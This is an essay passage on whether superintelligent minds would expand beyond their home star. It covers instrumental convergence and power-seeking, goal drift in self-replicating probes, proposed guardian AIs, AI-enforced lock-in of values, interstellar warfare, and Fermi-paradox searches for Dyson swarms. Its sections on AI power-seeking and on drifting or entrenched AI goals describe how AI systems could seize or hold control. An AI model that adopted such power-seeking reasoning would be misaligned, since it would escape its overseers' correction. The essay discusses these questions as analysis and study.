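Some philosophers doubt that we can predict such a mind's behaviour from what would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve a goal. Agents have several goals, and they may refuse to sacrifice the others. J. Dmitri Gallow modelled an agent with randomly chosen desires and concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One critic replied that his models leave out the actions at issue, which are those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Tarsney (2025),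 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little unless we know what the agent wants. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a mind that already ran a whole star system without rivals might well have that chance.

The point about sacrificing other goals is strongest when gaining power requires a large sacrifice, such as disempowering humanity, which is the case these philosophers mostly have in mind. Sending a probe to an empty star need not harm anyone, and it uses very little energy. The more serious problem is that the probe's descendants might develop different goals. After a few centuries they could control a star of their own and be as powerful as the mind that sent them.

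Accidental changes look preventable. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* compares probes with human cells, which divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, often without causing cancer. Putting one probe at every star in the galaxy would take only about 100 billion copies. This comparison is too favourable, because a 30-gram replicator that turned half of Mercury into a swarm would make about 5 × 10²⁴ copies in a single system, some 500 million times the number of cell divisions in a human life. But engineers can do much better than cells, since a 256-bit check code would miss only about one random error in 10⁷⁷.

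Even with a check code, a colony could change its goals. A superintelligence that learned from experience might revise them for what it considered good reasons, or lose a political struggle with others in its system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) predicts that some colonies will go badly wrong this way, and argues that punishing them from light-years away, after the damage, would be useless. It proposes that every probe carry a guardian superintelligence that stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony. The guardian would stop the colonists from seizing others' territory, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale, and would let no new probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves.

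This would make drift less dangerous without preventing it. But a flaw shared by all the guardians could endanger every colony, and varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only those few rules, and nobody can build anything that reliable today. A cautious mind might therefore delay its first launch while it worked on the problem, since it would lose little territory even by waiting a very long time.

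### Whether one launch is enough

A single successful launch by a few dissenters could undo a shared decision to stay at home. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government to be tempted to ban interstellar colonies, which would escape its control over population, competition and values. But he argues that the ban would fail if even one group got away and kept expanding.

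At least one group will probably get away if the system contains many independent groups and nobody stops them. If each of a million groups had a one-in-a-million chance of launching in any century, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one launch within the first century, and a launch within a thousand years would be almost certain.

A government could improve those odds considerably, because a secret launch would be difficult. A group with a billionth of a full Dyson swarm's power would need about four hours to supply the energy to launch a 15-tonne probe, carrying a 30-gram replicator, at 80 percent of light speed, but news of the launch could cross the swarm in 17 minutes. The same group could supply the energy for a 500-tonne craft at 1 percent of light speed in 40 seconds, but the government would have plenty of time to catch such a slow craft. A ban on leaving one star system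 therefore looks enforceable while the government remains united and watchful. Enforcement would get much harder after the first colony, as Hanson says, because officials at home would learn of a launch there only years later.

If one mind controlled the whole system, there would be no rebels to break the ban, and it would hold until that mind decided otherwise. But a swarm of fast minds might not stay a single mind for long, because a message would seem to them to take 32 years to cross the swarm.

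Once colonies have spread, the wishes of the first mind matter much less. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, because they descend from those who chose to move on. Olson adds that expansion could continue through any amount of drift if each newly settled galaxy found its own reason to settle the next. Some colonies could lack such a reason, as long as each colony founded, on average, more than one new colony that survived.

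## How early claims could fix the long-run future

If nothing could leave the solar system, whoever controlled the Sun would control everything that intelligence from Earth could ever use. Early settlers may divide up far more if expansion to other stars is possible, because all the stars in the affectable universe together give off about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun.

In the 2019 paper *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Seth Baum and colleagues sorted possible futures into four kinds. On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays roughly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more disasters seriously harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond its home planet. They doubted that the status quo could last. A mind that filled the solar system and stopped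 there would count as astronomical, so the fourth kind covers futures that differ in size by 20 orders of magnitude.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gives a low estimate of 100 trillion potential human lives lost for each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies. He still concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the only loss counted is the galaxies that move out of reach, the same cut in risk could justify a delay of about 55 million years.

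That calculation assumes humanity is a single group deciding when to leave. If there were several groups, one that waited a few decades could lose nearly everything to one that left earlier, provided the earlier group could keep what it claimed. Even human extinction might not leave the territory empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that if most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50 percent chance that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilization. He thinks preventing extinction mainly affects who occupies our part of the universe.

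### How a choice could become permanent

Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a division of power, becomes fixed for a very long time. In their 2022 paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. By this definition, a locked-in society can keep changing, for example by repeating the same booms and busts forever.

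Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could preserve a set of goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. MacAskill gives the example of a world government that wants to make its constitution permanent. The government could train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. The working copies would change as they learned, so the government would occasionally start up an original copy to check that they still had the goals they began with.

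Earlier regimes changed because their rulers died, their successors wanted other things, and inventions or foreign armies upset their plans. MacAskill expects advanced technology to weaken each of these causes of change. Rulers could live indefinitely, copy themselves, or design successors that shared their values. People could edit their own minds so that no argument would ever change their beliefs. Eventually there would be few inventions left to make.

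Rulers could build up to permanent control in stages, using ten secure years to arrange another twenty, then using those to arrange forty. Twenty such steps cover 10 million years. If each step had a 5 percent chance of failing, the regime would have a 36 percent chance of lasting that long. But if the risk started at 5 percent and halved at every step, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" therefore requires the risk to keep falling while the periods of control get longer.

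A mind could be stuck in this way even if it had every physical means of leaving. Suppose its makers wrote a rule against interstellar probes into its constitution. A million years later, it might have a full Dyson swarm and perfect replicators and still reject every proposal to launch because the original copy did. The same mechanism could also commit a mind to expanding forever.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody today can reliably give a very capable AI one exact set of goals. The original copy would also have to judge situations its makers never imagined, and faithful copies might disagree about them. MacAskill himself expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future will be.

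### Whether a star system is easy to hold

A permanent division of territory also requires that nobody can take it by force. Defence dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. On Earth it has never lasted, since attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. MacAskill suggests that it could last between stars, especially once there was nothing left to invent. The first allocation might then hold for as long as civilization did, apart from gifts and trades. If settlers could keep whatever they found, this would preserve the advantage of the groups that were strongest when settlement began. An auction of the stars would instead preserve the advantage of the richest groups.

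The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed argument for defence. Wiblin's *War in space* explains Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilization with the best technology that physics allows. The attacker has three main weapons.

A laser gives no warning because no signal can reach the target before its light does. Wiblin describes lasers across a whole galaxy firing 10³⁵ watts at one planet. By his figures, that would blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, although he says a few microseconds. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see a target in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that had moved unpredictably during that time.

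A missile travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but light from the launch reaches the target first. Defenders could use lasers to blind the missile or push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge points out that an invasion fleet would also have to carry its own fuel for braking, because it would get no help slowing down at its destination. Its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

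This analysis is about galaxies, and MacAskill's claim is about star systems, which are much closer together. The warning that a defender gets is

warning = d(1/v − 1)

where d is the distance in light-years and v is the missile's speed as a fraction of light speed. The table assumes that the defender sees the launch.

| Missile's speed | From Proxima Centauri | From 100 light-years | From Andromeda |
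|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.2 years | 100 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 6 months | 11 years | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 15 days | 1 year | 25,000 years |

Fifteen days is not long to defend a star system, especially for a defender who misses the launch. Lasers are also more useful at short range. An attacker near Alpha Centauri would aim using information less than nine years old when its beam arrived. A planet can't move out of the way, and a laser with the power of the Sun could supply enough energy to blow Earth apart in about a week.

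A Dyson swarm is harder to destroy. If a collector changed its speed by one metre a second just after the attacker last observed it, it would be hundreds of thousands of kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived. The attacker could widen the beam to cover the whole swarm, but the full output of a star like the Sun, spread over a disc as wide as Earth's orbit, would be only four times as intense as the sunlight the collectors already receive. That might ruin delicate equipment, but it wouldn't vaporize the swarm.

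An attacker with a thousand such stars could deliver a thousand times as much, enough to heat a dark surface to about 2,600 K and melt iron. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, guesses that an attacker would have to use five times the resources of a defender, or perhaps twenty times. If the ratio is five to one, a neighbour with six stars could still overpower a defender with one, provided it could use all six in the attack. A lasting peace between unequal powers would need a much larger advantage for defenders, or alliances among the weaker powers.

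A good defence also slows thinking. Wiblin says a careful civilization would take its stars apart and scatter the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, so that attacking it would be, in Millidge's phrase, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Signals would take longer to cross a mind scattered this way, but a mind packed into a planet-sized computer to think quickly would be the easiest target.

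### Dangers that distance does not stop

Within the solar system, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects favour the attacker in space today. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, thinks giant lasers could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. He expects the distances of the outer solar system and beyond to prevent such sudden attacks. So defence probably gets easier with distance, and a mind could be safe from attackers at other stars but very vulnerable to rivals around its own.

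Some attacks would destroy territory rather than capture it. One speculative example is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Nobody knows whether physics allows anyone to trigger it. If it does, no settlement in the decay's path could defend itself, so a star's owner would be secure only if nobody else triggered it. Across billions of independent star systems, even a tiny chance of someone doing so in each one would add up.

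Ideas can also travel at light speed. A message containing a hostile AI, or an ideology that persuaded people to surrender, would arrive without needing to slow down. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that a message needs a recipient, and that some colonies would deliberately cut themselves off. Isolation could protect those colonies, but it would make treaties and shared defence much harder.

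### Whether arriving first is enough

A faster craft can leave later and still arrive first. A craft travelling at 10 percent of light speed takes 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri. A rival that left 20 years later at twice the speed would get there a year sooner. At the same speeds, a rival heading for a star 100 light-years away could leave almost 500 years later and still arrive first. A head start is hard to overcome only when the first craft travels close to light speed.

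A new settlement also needs time to prepare its defences. A colony might take 31 years to build its swarm of collectors, the same time as at Mercury. If two equally fast fleets left for the same star a year apart, the second would find a settler with a year's worth of collectors and little protection. Fighting over that star would make sense only if good stars were scarce, and at first they wouldn't be. A rule that settlers could keep what they found might therefore produce a stable division, but its stability would depend partly on latecomers having other stars to settle.

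### Three stages of competition

Stone doubts that the race to other stars will decide much. He describes three stages at which one group could take control of the long-run future. On Earth, a group could do so by controlling the most powerful superintelligence or the best self-replicating machines. If nobody won there, a group could take control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. The contest would move to the rest of the galaxy only if that failed too. He guesses that the first stage has 70 percent of the influence on the outcome, the second 30 percent, and the third almost none.

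His argument compares two groups that both want to claim the galaxy. One sends a craft to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm of collectors there, and the other builds one around the Sun. The second group gets enormous power sooner, and can use it to block the laser pushing the first group's craft or to send out faster craft of its own. It could also place collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

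Small leads could matter a great deal in the second stage. If two groups double their machines at the same rate, one that starts earlier by a time L is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of a year, a one-year lead gives the leader two-thirds of the material when it runs out. If machines double every month, the same lead is worth a factor of about 4,000, and the second group gets almost nothing. Stone gives the example of a $500 million project that nobody challenges for four years. By then, he calculates, a rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. But this assumes that the rival has stood still, when any group with the same machines would probably have been using them on Earth.

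The leader would also need its rivals to leave it alone. A podcast summary from Forethought (2026) suggests that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and that the country might lock others out of space. It also lists ways to fight back, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. The researcher Avi Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude its rivals but not to use it. If attack is easier than defence near Earth, the leader could destroy its rivals' first collectors, but the rivals could also destroy the leader's.

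MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry more about the third stage. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that settlement of other stars could follow soon after the first industry in space, and that the first settlers could indefinitely hold what they took. They also worry about the solar system, where a country or company could dominate the others just by gathering resources first, without attacking anyone.

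Going by the energy figures, Stone's last two stages would probably overlap. Even a very thin swarm could power launches, so a group could leave long before anyone controlled the Sun. Suppose one group launched at 80 percent of light speed, and another took over the whole solar system ten years later and launched at 99 percent. The later probes would overtake the earlier ones about 42 light-years out. The early group might keep the roughly 1,200 stars within that distance and lose nearly everything beyond them. Stone is probably right that control of the Sun would be a huge advantage, but a small group might need only one of those stars to survive.

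Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each side counts as settling the future. Stone looks for the moment when a single group could take control, and he thinks many competitors spreading through the galaxy would make that very unlikely. MacAskill also counts a permanent division among many owners, such as a thousand groups each keeping a thousandth of the galaxy forever.

### Whether anything besides expansion can compete

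An owner who could be overtaken or attacked might have to spend everything on growth. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes one version of this worry, in which everyone wastes resources on a race they would all prefer to run more slowly. A binding agreement would make them all better off, so there is some hope they would reach one.

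In the other version, some competitors, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", want only to grow and consume. Normally, a mind that cares about happiness or beauty can copy a ruthless rival's methods and differ only in how it uses the resources it gains. This is the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It might fail against a locust that would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A mind that wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy that, and it couldn't negotiate either, because the locust doesn't regard the burning as a loss.

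How much this matters depends on how much energy extra speed takes. A mind whose probes travel at 99 percent of light speed can never meet a rival much more than 1 percent faster, but that gap could still be enough for it to lose. Against probes at 99.99 percent, it would arrive 31 years late at a distance of 3,100 light-years, and the rival could have finished a swarm by then. Matching the rival's speed with Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket would take about 670 times the energy, so launching their 165 billion probes would use two months of the Sun's output instead of two hours. A mind that wanted to make art could use that much energy once and still have billions of years of starlight for art.

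Locusts would therefore have a decisive advantage only if burning far more fuel kept giving them a useful lead. Dust might prevent this, because collisions with it are more likely to destroy faster probes. Forethought considers it unclear whether anyone could quickly turn most of a star's energy into faster or more numerous probes. Military competition could be worse than a race, because arsenals have no limit comparable to the speed of light. If attack were easier than defence, a peaceful mind might have to match a locust's weapons indefinitely.

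Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. A mind with scruples might refuse to lie or cause suffering, might have fragile humans to protect, and might spend resources on preventing value drift in its colonies. He thinks the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition, at least from locust-like values. He finds this remedy frightening too, because it means stopping some kinds of mind from existing or growing, and the same power could bring tyranny or stagnation. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be completely worthless, since they would have to be superintelligent to compete, and such minds might be conscious.

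### Rules for claiming space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about what it allows companies to do with material they extract. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. A post on Marginal Revolution (2026) predicts that governments will build on this on the Moon by tolerating exclusive zones around working sites, then granting long concessions, and finally letting owners sell the right to develop land around their installations. Zitelmann (2026), in *Space Squatters Will Open the Final Frontier*, welcomes settlement before legal title, as in the American West, and points out that space has no indigenous people to displace.

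That may be a sensible way to get a lunar mine built, and a government on Earth could fairly easily correct a mistake by taxing the mine or cancelling its concession. The same rule applied to other stars would reward whoever had the best rockets in a particular decade, and no government could easily change the result. Zitelmann's point about displacement also leaves out everyone who arrives later.

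Other proposals would share control from the start. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2026) draws lessons for settlers from the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, which coordinate radio and mail between countries. These bodies work partly because every member wants its signals and letters to get through. Settlements on Mars would have similar reasons to cooperate, but colonies that could never trade with each other might not.

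Launch companies are an easier place to begin. *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a 2026 paper from the Bennett School in Cambridge, compares the concentration of launch capacity with the rise of the East India Companies, which also gained power on a frontier where the law was unclear. The paper proposes that the United States use its space contracts to impose conditions on competition and access to data (Bennett School, 2026). It also notes that this may not happen, because holding SpaceX back would slow the country down in its race with China.

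MacAskill and Moorhouse want international agreements well before anyone can reach the stars, while countries still don't know who would win a race. If the agreements clearly outlawed a grab for resources, other countries would be more likely to stop one in time. An agreement would be much harder to enforce after the probes had left, unless each one carried a guardian of the kind Forethought proposes. The guardians could also enforce contracts between distant colonies. Without them, someone in the Andromeda galaxy could break a contract with someone on Earth, who would keep honoring it for 2.5 million years before finding out.

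The guardians would be a form of lock-in, so Forethought suggests delaying departure until people have thought carefully about the rules, and letting legitimate authorities update them afterwards. The guardians might also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had put the galaxies out of contact, so that a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Updates would help nearby colonies most, because a correction sent from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. Until it arrived, settlers there would live under the rules the first probe carried.

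## What the silent sky says about the three views

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues where all the aliens were. The Fermi paradox is the tension between reasons to expect many alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. Armstrong and Sandberg give the usual reasons. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so if only one in a billion had produced an intelligent species, there would have been about 250 of them. Most Earth-like planets are older than Earth, so many of those species would have had a head start. Even slow ships could settle the galaxy's disc in 50 million to a billion years, well under the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

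Any of those species might have built a superintelligence that used up its home system. If such minds usually went on to other stars, some should have reached the Sun by now, or at least have changed other stars in ways astronomers could see. The lack of any sign might therefore be evidence that such minds usually stay where they are.

Armstrong and Sandberg made the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, nearly all those within about a billion light-years. Someone who thinks the Milky Way is empty by chance must also explain why nobody came from the others.

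### What each view predicts

| View | Visitors here | Visibly altered galaxies | Swarms around single stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ends in collapse | No | No | For a while, then dust |
| Growth stops by choice | No | No | Possibly |
| Growth turns inward | No | No | Possibly, for a while |
| Growth continues outward | Yes, unless civilizations are rare or late | Yes, unless civilizations are rare or late | Yes, in large groups |

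Here, "silence" means that nobody has arrived or visibly altered a galaxy. The first three views predict silence however common civilizations are. The last column differs because a mind that stayed at home and used all its star's energy would glow with waste heat. Turning inward would not hide the glow, since a denser computer must still shed all the energy it uses.

### How far silence should change a belief

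Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that advanced minds usually expand and that they never do. Let s be the chance of silence if they usually expand. Silence is certain if they never do, so Bayes' rule gives

P(never expand, given silence) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

If minds do expand, and an average of m expanding civilizations should have reached us or become visible by now, then s = e^(−m).

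| Expected number, m | Chance of silence, s | Belief that minds never expand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 37% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 99% | just over 50% |

How much we can conclude from the silent sky depends on m, the expected number of visitors, which nobody has measured. If m is ten, the silence almost settles whether intelligence can expand after exhausting its local resources, but if m is 0.01, it is almost no evidence either way.

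In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating such numbers as known. They start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilizations the galaxy contains. Three factors cover the formation of stars and habitable planets. The others are the share of those planets on which life begins, the share of these that produce intelligence, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and how long they stay detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor.

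A simplified example with nine factors shows the problem. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew all nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors were sometimes small together.

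The real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how readily life begins. The chance that a working molecule assembles itself at random falls exponentially with its size, so even modest uncertainty about the size required makes the rate enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues represented this uncertainty with a bell curve whose standard deviation was 50 orders of magnitude. Their average estimate was 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, yet they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in it and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

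They then adjusted these figures for different kinds of silence. Hearing nothing from nearby stars raises the 52 percent to 57 at most. Finding no galaxy-wide civilization among 100,000 galaxies raises it to 66, assuming there is an even chance that such civilizations are possible and that, if they are, one intelligent species in a hundred would become one. The lack of any settlement in our part of the galaxy has a much larger effect, raising the 52 percent to 99.6 and the 38 percent to 85.

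The last pair of figures gives a value for s. Silence is practically certain if we are alone, so by Bayes' rule the overall chance of silence in the settlement model is 0.38/0.85, or about 45 percent. With s = 0.45, a 50 percent belief that minds never expand rises to 69 percent, and a 10 percent belief rises to 20 percent. This shift is worth taking into account, but it is far from proof that minds never expand.

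The lack of settlement mostly changes estimates of how often life begins. It cuts the median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of about 10³⁷ but leaves the median lifetime of a civilization roughly unchanged. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct or that interstellar travel is impossible. They say this could change if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. For example, finding that life began independently on Mars would make it much harder to believe that life very rarely begins, and the silence could then be strong evidence against expansion.

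### Expanding civilizations that are still out of sight

Silence also fits the outward view if expanding civilizations exist but have not reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models this possibility, starting from a different puzzle, why humans seem to have appeared early.

Suppose that n very unlikely steps lie between dead matter and advanced life. The chance that a planet completes them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate, which gives a planet that stays habitable twice as long 64 times the chance. Most stars outlast the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. To explain why we appeared so early, Hanson and colleagues propose that "grabby" civilizations, which keep expanding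 and visibly change whatever they occupy, will soon fill the universe, and that species like ours can arise only before that happens.

Their model needs three numbers. They estimate n from the history of life on Earth, and they use the date when we appeared to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilizations. A civilization that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so any place from which it is visible will soon be inside it. In their simulation with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters of new civilizations could already see another one. Since we can't, they infer a higher speed. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion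 years.

Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) calculates the probability that at least one such civilization is visible from here as 1 − v³, where v is the civilization's expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The result relies on the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to theories on which observers like us are more likely to exist. This assumption favours a universe with many civilizations, but our untouched galaxy is evidence against too many, and together these narrow the estimate. The middle column of the table ignores the expansion of space.

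| Speed of expansion | Time in view before arriving from a billion light-years away | Chance that at least one is visible now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 80% | 250 million years | 49% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

Philosophers dispute the self-indication assumption, and Olson's earlier estimates, which used its main rival, were somewhat less hopeful. "Visible" also means visible to someone who could examine galaxies billions of light-years away. Olson (2018) modelled 81 scenarios in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, and in nearly all of them an observer would have to search at least 250 million light-years in every direction to expect to find one galaxy-spanning civilization. Finding nothing in nearby galaxies is therefore roughly what we would expect if the outward view were right.

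Hanson's model rests on very few facts, and it assumes that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early, but if planets can support advanced life for at most 10 billion years, then with n = 6 humans are somewhere in the earliest 11 percent, which is not very strange.

Under the model, we should expect at least one other civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilizations never expand for each one that does. Finding the ruins of even one such civilization would therefore be evidence that civilizations rarely expand, which would make our own expansion look less likely.

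### Searches for galaxies that glow

A swarm at a few hundred kelvins gives off its waste heat as mid-infrared light, and most searches for that light use the all-sky maps made by the WISE satellite.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) compared the infrared and radio brightness of about 16,000 sources, also without success. In 2016, Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies for any hidden completely behind very cold screens. He found none, but his search could not have detected a civilization that took only part of a galaxy's light.

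*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) puts the limit for about 20,000 galaxies at 1.7 to 2.9 percent of their starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this calculation uses the brightness of a standard Milky Way instead of each galaxy's own. It also leaves out galaxies with unusual infrared colours, the ones where a civilization might be hiding.

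Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 nearby galaxies one by one. Tests with artificial signals added to the data showed that, in galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that took 4 or 5 percent of the light. They found no real ones. If a search of N galaxies finds none, the true share is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, or 2.3 percent for 129 galaxies. After allowing for swarms they would have missed, they conclude that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms taking a quarter of their starlight.

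A frugal civilization would be harder to find. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, but small, dim stars are far more common and last much longer. A civilization could occupy nearly all the small stars and hardly change the galaxy's brightness. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that the searches are evidence against loud, galaxy-wide civilizations but don't rule out quiet expansion by machines. It recommends looking for artefacts closer to Earth, such as in images of the Moon.

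Quiet expansion makes more sense for explorers, who might need only a billionth of a star's light to launch more probes, than for a mind that left home because it had run out of energy. Such a mind would have little reason to leave most of a new star's light unused.

### Searches for single stars with swarms

Searches of individual stars test the stay-at-home views more directly. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and picked out seven candidates, labelled A to G. All were small red stars that seemed to give off an extra 7 to 17 percent of their light as infrared. A later *Project Hephaistos* paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) added three more, H to J, and found nothing unusual about the stars themselves.

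The most likely explanation is that a dusty galaxy lies far behind each star and that WISE's blurry images merge the two. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked this with older images and radio surveys. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed two candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope.

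| Candidate | Evidence of a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | The Webb telescope shows one about an arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio observations confirm one |
| B, C | Strong evidence in older images and position measurements |
| A | A radio source suggests one |
| H, J | Marginal |
| F, I | None so far |

Candidates F and I look like the best ones remaining, but Ren and colleagues had found no obvious sign of a background galaxy at D or E either. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

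They also explain why Suazo and colleagues expected so few of these coincidences. About 1.2 stars in 100,000 should have a suitable galaxy close behind them. That team applied the rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because of the galaxy behind them. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases, although many of those would have failed other tests.

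Astronomers have no confirmed Dyson swarm of any size. This is weak evidence against the idea that minds commonly fill their home systems and stop there. It is weak because the 5 million stars searched are only about one in 50,000 of those in the galaxy, and because a civilization that collapsed or stopped early might never build a swarm.

### Explanations that need everyone to behave alike

If civilizations are common, anyone who holds a stay-at-home view has to explain why almost none of them expanded. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a disaster that destroyed 99 percent of civilizations would do little to resolve the paradox. The table shows the largest share of civilizations that could have expanded while leaving an even chance that none from those 2.6 million galaxies reached us, assuming that every civilization had the two-billion-year head start.

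| How common civilizations are | Largest share that could have expanded |
|---|---|
| One per galaxy | 1 in 3.8 million |
| One per thousand galaxies | 1 in 3,800 |
| One per million galaxies | about 1 in 4 |

In the first row, asymptotic burnout, voluntary restraint and transcension would all have to be extraordinarily reliable, since a few dissenters with one working probe could break the pattern. In the last row, they add almost nothing to the explanation, because rarity already accounts for the silence.

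*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 years would fit the silence even if every Earth-like planet produced intelligent life, but only if practically no civilization lasts longer. Slow growth could also fit the silence, but a frontier that kept moving would have to advance at less than about 6 kilometres a second, slower than the Voyager probes, to leave the Milky Way unfilled after five billion years. If civilizations usually build a superintelligence that destroys them, that would not explain the silence, because the superintelligence could then expand in their place.

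A physical obstacle would be a better explanation because it would stop every civilization without their having to agree. For example, if machines could never copy themselves reliably at another star, the galaxy would stay silent however many civilizations it contained. The silence should make such an obstacle somewhat more believable. But the obstacle would have to stop slow craft as well as fast ones, and nobody has identified anything in known physics that would stop both.

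The silence is strong evidence against the view that civilizations are common, usually expand, and are easy to see when they do, but it cannot show which part of that view is wrong. It is also evidence only about what other minds have usually done. If there are no other minds, then none have tried to leave a star system and failed. Finding several very old swarms, each around a single star with untouched neighbours, would be better evidence that minds get stuck.
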